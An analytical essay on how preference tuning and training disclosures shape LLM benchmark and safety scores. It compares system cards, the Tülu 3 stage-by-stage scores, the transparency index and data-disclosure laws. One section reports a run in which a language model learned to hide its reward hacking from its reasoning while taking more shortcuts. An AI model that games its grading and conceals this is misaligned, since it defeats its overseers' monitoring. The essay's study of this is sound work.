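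Giving models equal extra training before comparing them removes much of the effect of each developer's own tuning. In one question-answering ranking, Google's Gemma-2-9B base model came first and its instruction-tuned version came 17th, but after equal training they ranked first and second. The second ranking is useful for choosing a model to adapt, since the original might have put someone off a version that adapts well, but not for judging which developer's preference tuning works better.

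The method also has practical limits. It requires access to fine-tuning, which some companies don't readily offer for their commercial models, and a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for a training set by using reinforcement learning at test time. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, closer together, much as supervised training does. But it still changes the model, so it doesn't solve the access problem for closed models.

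Giving every model the same training before testing is also the wrong correction for most safety scores. A refusal test is supposed to measure how the released model responds to dangerous requests, which depends on its developer's safety training. Teaching every model to refuse before the test would erase the difference that matters to users. Even unrelated training could distort the result, since Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made a model fulfil more harmful requests.

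### Comparing finished products

A buyer who plans to use a model as is may not care whether its score came from pretraining or tuning, since both are part of the product. A model that answers clearly is more useful than one that doesn't, even if the clarity comes from good preference data. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend testing models without extra training to judge whether they are ready for use, and after equal training to judge how well they could be adapted.

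A buyer can use an ordinary comparison of scores if the tested version is the one on sale, both models get the same prompts and marking, the gap is larger than chance would produce, and the tests resemble the buyer's own tasks. Maverick's second place on Arena came from a different version than the one released, so it was a poor guide even for a buyer who wanted exactly what Arena voters wanted. The downloadable model's 32nd place was a better guide for that buyer, though it didn't show whether the base model or the tuning was responsible.

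A gap between two developers' scores doesn't show what caused it. If a model trained with PPO beats a competitor's model trained with DPO, a customer may have good reason to buy the first model, but the result is a poor reason to switch algorithms. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 had the same base model and both used PPO, yet their reasoning scores differed by 29 points. To attribute a gain to preference tuning, a reader needs at least the same model's score on the same test before that tuning, which the developer may not have disclosed.

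## What developers' reports say about tuning data

Readers can attribute part of a model's score to preference tuning only if they know what data the developer used and how the model scored before that stage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish long reports about their models but write at most a sentence about preference data. The Allen Institute for AI, whose models are less capable than theirs, publishes its preference pairs and its models' scores after each stage of training.

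### The current system cards

Google mentions preference data directly, but only in passing. In a July 2026 summary for its Gemini models, Google (2026) lists "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". The same words appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, and in Google's summary for Gemma 4, a model anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes that newer model's training data only by naming the model it was built on, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

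The label "human-preference data" is of little help in predicting how a dataset will affect scores. HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes both record human preferences, but tuning on HH-RLHF slightly raised Tülu 2's safety score, while tuning on the Arena votes lowered it sharply.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference data, raters or reward models. It does describe data that could have been used for SFT, preference tuning or both. OpenAI's vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, and experienced professionals produced examples of office work. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data. OpenAI also used unnamed specialised models, some from other companies, for purposes that may include instruction following and safety.

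The summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A later version such as GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore have different tuning data without a new description. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from its pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. This doesn't show how much each contributed.

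Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its training section and those in earlier cards. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data, and its table of contents lists a section on crowd workers. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 was slightly more specific, and said that crowd workers' tasks included choosing between answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June release, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic didn't disclose.

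The table sets these documents beside the Tülu 3 release from 2024.

| Developer and models | Preference data | Who supplies or judges it | Tested and released versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | Part of a "proprietary mix", with no breakdown | Crowd workers, among others | One underlying model with two sets of safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not mentioned in the training summary | Vendors, professionals, users and other models supply training data of some kind | Refusals can be stricter for users flagged as high risk |
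| Google, Gemini | Named, without amounts or sources | People, with no further detail | Some cards refer to an earlier model for training data |
| Google, Gemma 4 (open-weight) | Named in the same words as for Gemini | People, with no further detail | Anyone can download and retest the model |
| Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 | Published in full | GPT-4o scored answers from many models | Anyone can download the model from each stage |

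### Which version, and whose scores

A model's name doesn't always identify the version that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. This difference was openly disclosed, unlike the one between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, but it still affects the scores.

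In the June card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when Fable's safety classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 when they did. Suppose Mythos gets 90% of a biology test right, Opus 4.8 gets 70%, and the classifiers trigger on 30% of the questions. If those questions are no harder than the rest, a biologist who has access only to Fable should expect it to score about 84% rather than 90%.

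For the 5.1 versions, Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Refusals in these tests came from the model itself, not a separate filter, so the results are useful for judging the effects of training but less so for judging the product most people use.

OpenAI trained Astra to change which requests it refuses when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk. This changes the model itself rather than only adding filters, so one released model can have two refusal rates on the same prompts. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless OpenAI states which setting it tested.

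Scores for competing models are also hard to compare, because a developer can either run a competitor's model itself or copy the competitor's published score. When Google reported results for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, it generally used the scores its competitors had published. Copying scores avoids accusations of testing a competitor badly, but the prompts and marking may then differ between columns of the same table. A change in marking alone moved Llama 4 Scout's score on one index by 7 points.

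The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) counted 19 rows in Google's comparison table for Gemini 4 Argon and found that Google itself had tested Argon in ten of them. The site is machine-run, so its count needs checking. Even if the count is right, Google could still have copied rivals' scores in those ten rows.

### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3 8B's scores after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model. The average in the table covers 12 tests, including three not shown, and the safety score is an average of six tests.

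| Test | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | Final Tülu 3 | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
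| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Average | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |

DPO accounts for 4.0 of the 4.4 points that the average gained after SFT. AlpacaEval 2 rose 21.1 points during DPO, which contributed about 1.8 of those 4.0 points. The other 11 scores rose by an average of 2.5 points.

Of the 11.4 points gained on GSM8K after SFT, 8.1 came during DPO and 3.3 came later. Without the middle column, a reader might credit the whole gain to the final stage, because that stage included mathematics problems with checkable answers.

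Tülu 3's safety score fell by 5.9 points during DPO and by another 1.7 in the final stage. The finished model still scored 10.3 points higher than Meta's on these tests, but readers who saw only the last two columns would not have known that it had been safer earlier in training. The drop may have come from the preference data, which also made Geng and colleagues' model easier to jailbreak.

Small score changes between training stages aren't always meaningful. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 2.3-point drop during DPO is about four problems and could be due to chance. The Allen Institute also used these benchmarks to guide its choices during development, which may have made the gains larger than they would be on new ones.

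Tülu 3 averaged 1.8 points below Meta's assistant after SFT and 2.2 points above it after DPO, so it took the lead during preference tuning. This doesn't show that Meta had worse preference data. Meta's model could have started from a lower score after SFT and gained more from its own preference tuning, and checking this would require Meta's scores after each stage.

Published data and intermediate models also let other researchers run experiments the developer didn't. Pan et al. and Geng et al. both built on the SFT version of Tülu 3, and other researchers traced OLMo 3's lower safety and increased sycophancy to its DPO stage. Outside researchers can't do this with the latest commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because the preference data and intermediate versions aren't public.

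### When a training detail changes a safety result

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

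The model in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts more than it learned to stop taking them. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

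If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end.

| Shortcuts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts than before, but either of two measures would have looked like progress in a system card. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a fall of about 10%, and one who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have reported a fall of 61%.

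Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the first one. The first run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Google cited the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

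The penalty came from reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, but a reward model trained on preference pairs could have the same effect if a developer let it score the reasoning as well as the answer. If raters dislike seeing a model discuss a shortcut, their preferences might teach it to hide shortcuts. A low rate of stated shortcuts is therefore reassuring only if the reader knows that training didn't reward or penalize the reasoning, which a developer can disclose in one sentence.

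OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, according to the card's change log. It clarified which tests it had constructed after training, and how a honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to training. A model that has trained on similar scenarios may pass a test by recognising them, so the same score is stronger evidence of good behaviour in new situations if the test is unlike anything in the training data. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

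### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third and latest edition of a project led from Stanford University, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. It reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41.

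Scores fell partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

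These changes don't explain everything, because companies' scores changed by very different amounts. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer gained. IBM scored 95, the highest total in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Training data was among the weakest areas of disclosure. The indicators closest to preference data cover how a company acquires data, including new data written by people and the instructions those people receive. None covers preference data alone, so the overall score is only a rough guide to how much a company discloses about tuning.

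In answers reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google wrote that it acquired data "using most of these industry methods" and mentioned human preference data as an example. It still scored zero for data acquisition methods, because it hadn't stated which methods it used.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the other eight, but DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) scored below the average for all 13. Researchers can test and retrain these two companies' models without knowing which preference pairs shaped them.

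### The European summary and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Both cover preference data in principle, but neither requires enough detail to explain a benchmark score.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The Act's preamble describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's guidance on the summary template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it also covers preference pairs used to train a model.

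The form has no question about preference pairs. It divides data by source into public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data, synthetic data and other data. A preference pair could belong in several of these categories at once, for example if a user wrote the prompt, two models wrote the answers and a contractor chose between them.

The form has no box for preference data, so companies can fill it in differently. Google mentioned such data in the box for other relevant characteristics of the training data, while OpenAI used that box to describe the range of topics, places, languages and formats in its corpus. The difference may just reflect what each company chose to write, so it doesn't show that only Google uses human preferences.

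In the section on user data, OpenAI states that it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. It doesn't say whether these interactions include ratings or choices between two answers. This matters for preference tuning because a conversation can't serve as a preference pair without a judgement of which answer is better.

The size ranges on the form are also far too wide to reveal changes in the amount of preference data. OpenAI selected the top range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. A million preference pairs with 1,000 tokens each would contain a billion tokens, or 0.01% of 10 trillion. OpenAI could double its preference data or remove all of it without changing its answer. Yet 60,908 pairs, or about 61 million tokens at the same length, raised Tülu 2's truthfulness score by 12.7 points.

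California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including the datasets' sources, approximate size and purpose. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the data, whether they used synthetic data, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material.

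AB 2013 comes closer than the EU form to requiring developers to describe preference data. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, and developers must describe the types of labels in labelled datasets. A mark that one answer is better than another counts as a label, but a developer could probably describe it in a few words. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the answer pairs, the instructions given to raters, the tuning method or any benchmark scores.

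The two laws therefore help more with questions about where data came from than with how the data affected the model. A publisher may learn that a company crawled websites like its own, but a researcher will learn almost nothing from either document about why a model refuses fewer requests than its predecessor.

### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the reason developers give most openly for withholding details of their tuning data. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld details of its data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Good preference data can be valuable to a rival. Even a short description of how to make it may save a competitor a great deal of money, since Geng and colleagues matched the results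 of the original Tülu 3 data using answers from two small models.

IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, which shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. It doesn't show that OpenAI could do so at the same cost, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies with this business model received about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about how they built their models.

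*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests a different explanation for the middling scores of large AI companies: they disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score, but have little to gain from a very high one. If that is right, voluntary disclosure won't improve much unless customers or governments ask for more.

Contracts and privacy are better reasons to withhold the pairs than a description of them. A data supplier may not want its name or work made public, and a conversation with ChatGPT may contain details that identify the user even after filtering. But a company could still publish the number of pairs, the share judged by people and the share of answers written by the model being tuned. The last figure would be especially useful for safety, since Wang and colleagues' models were safest after training on their own answers.

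Disclosure can also make a model easier to attack or a test easier to game. Someone with the safety pairs could look for kinds of request they don't cover, and a developer with the test prompts could train on them. These are sound reasons to keep some prompts private, but they don't apply to a score from before preference tuning, which reveals no prompts. Secrecy can also hide gaming, as when Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4.

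A more technical objection is that a developer may have no score from before preference tuning, for example if it distils several specialist models into one. It could still train a smaller model with and without the preference data and publish both sets of scores. The results might not apply exactly to the full-sized model, but Google's small run with the misplaced penalty was informative even though it was never part of a product.
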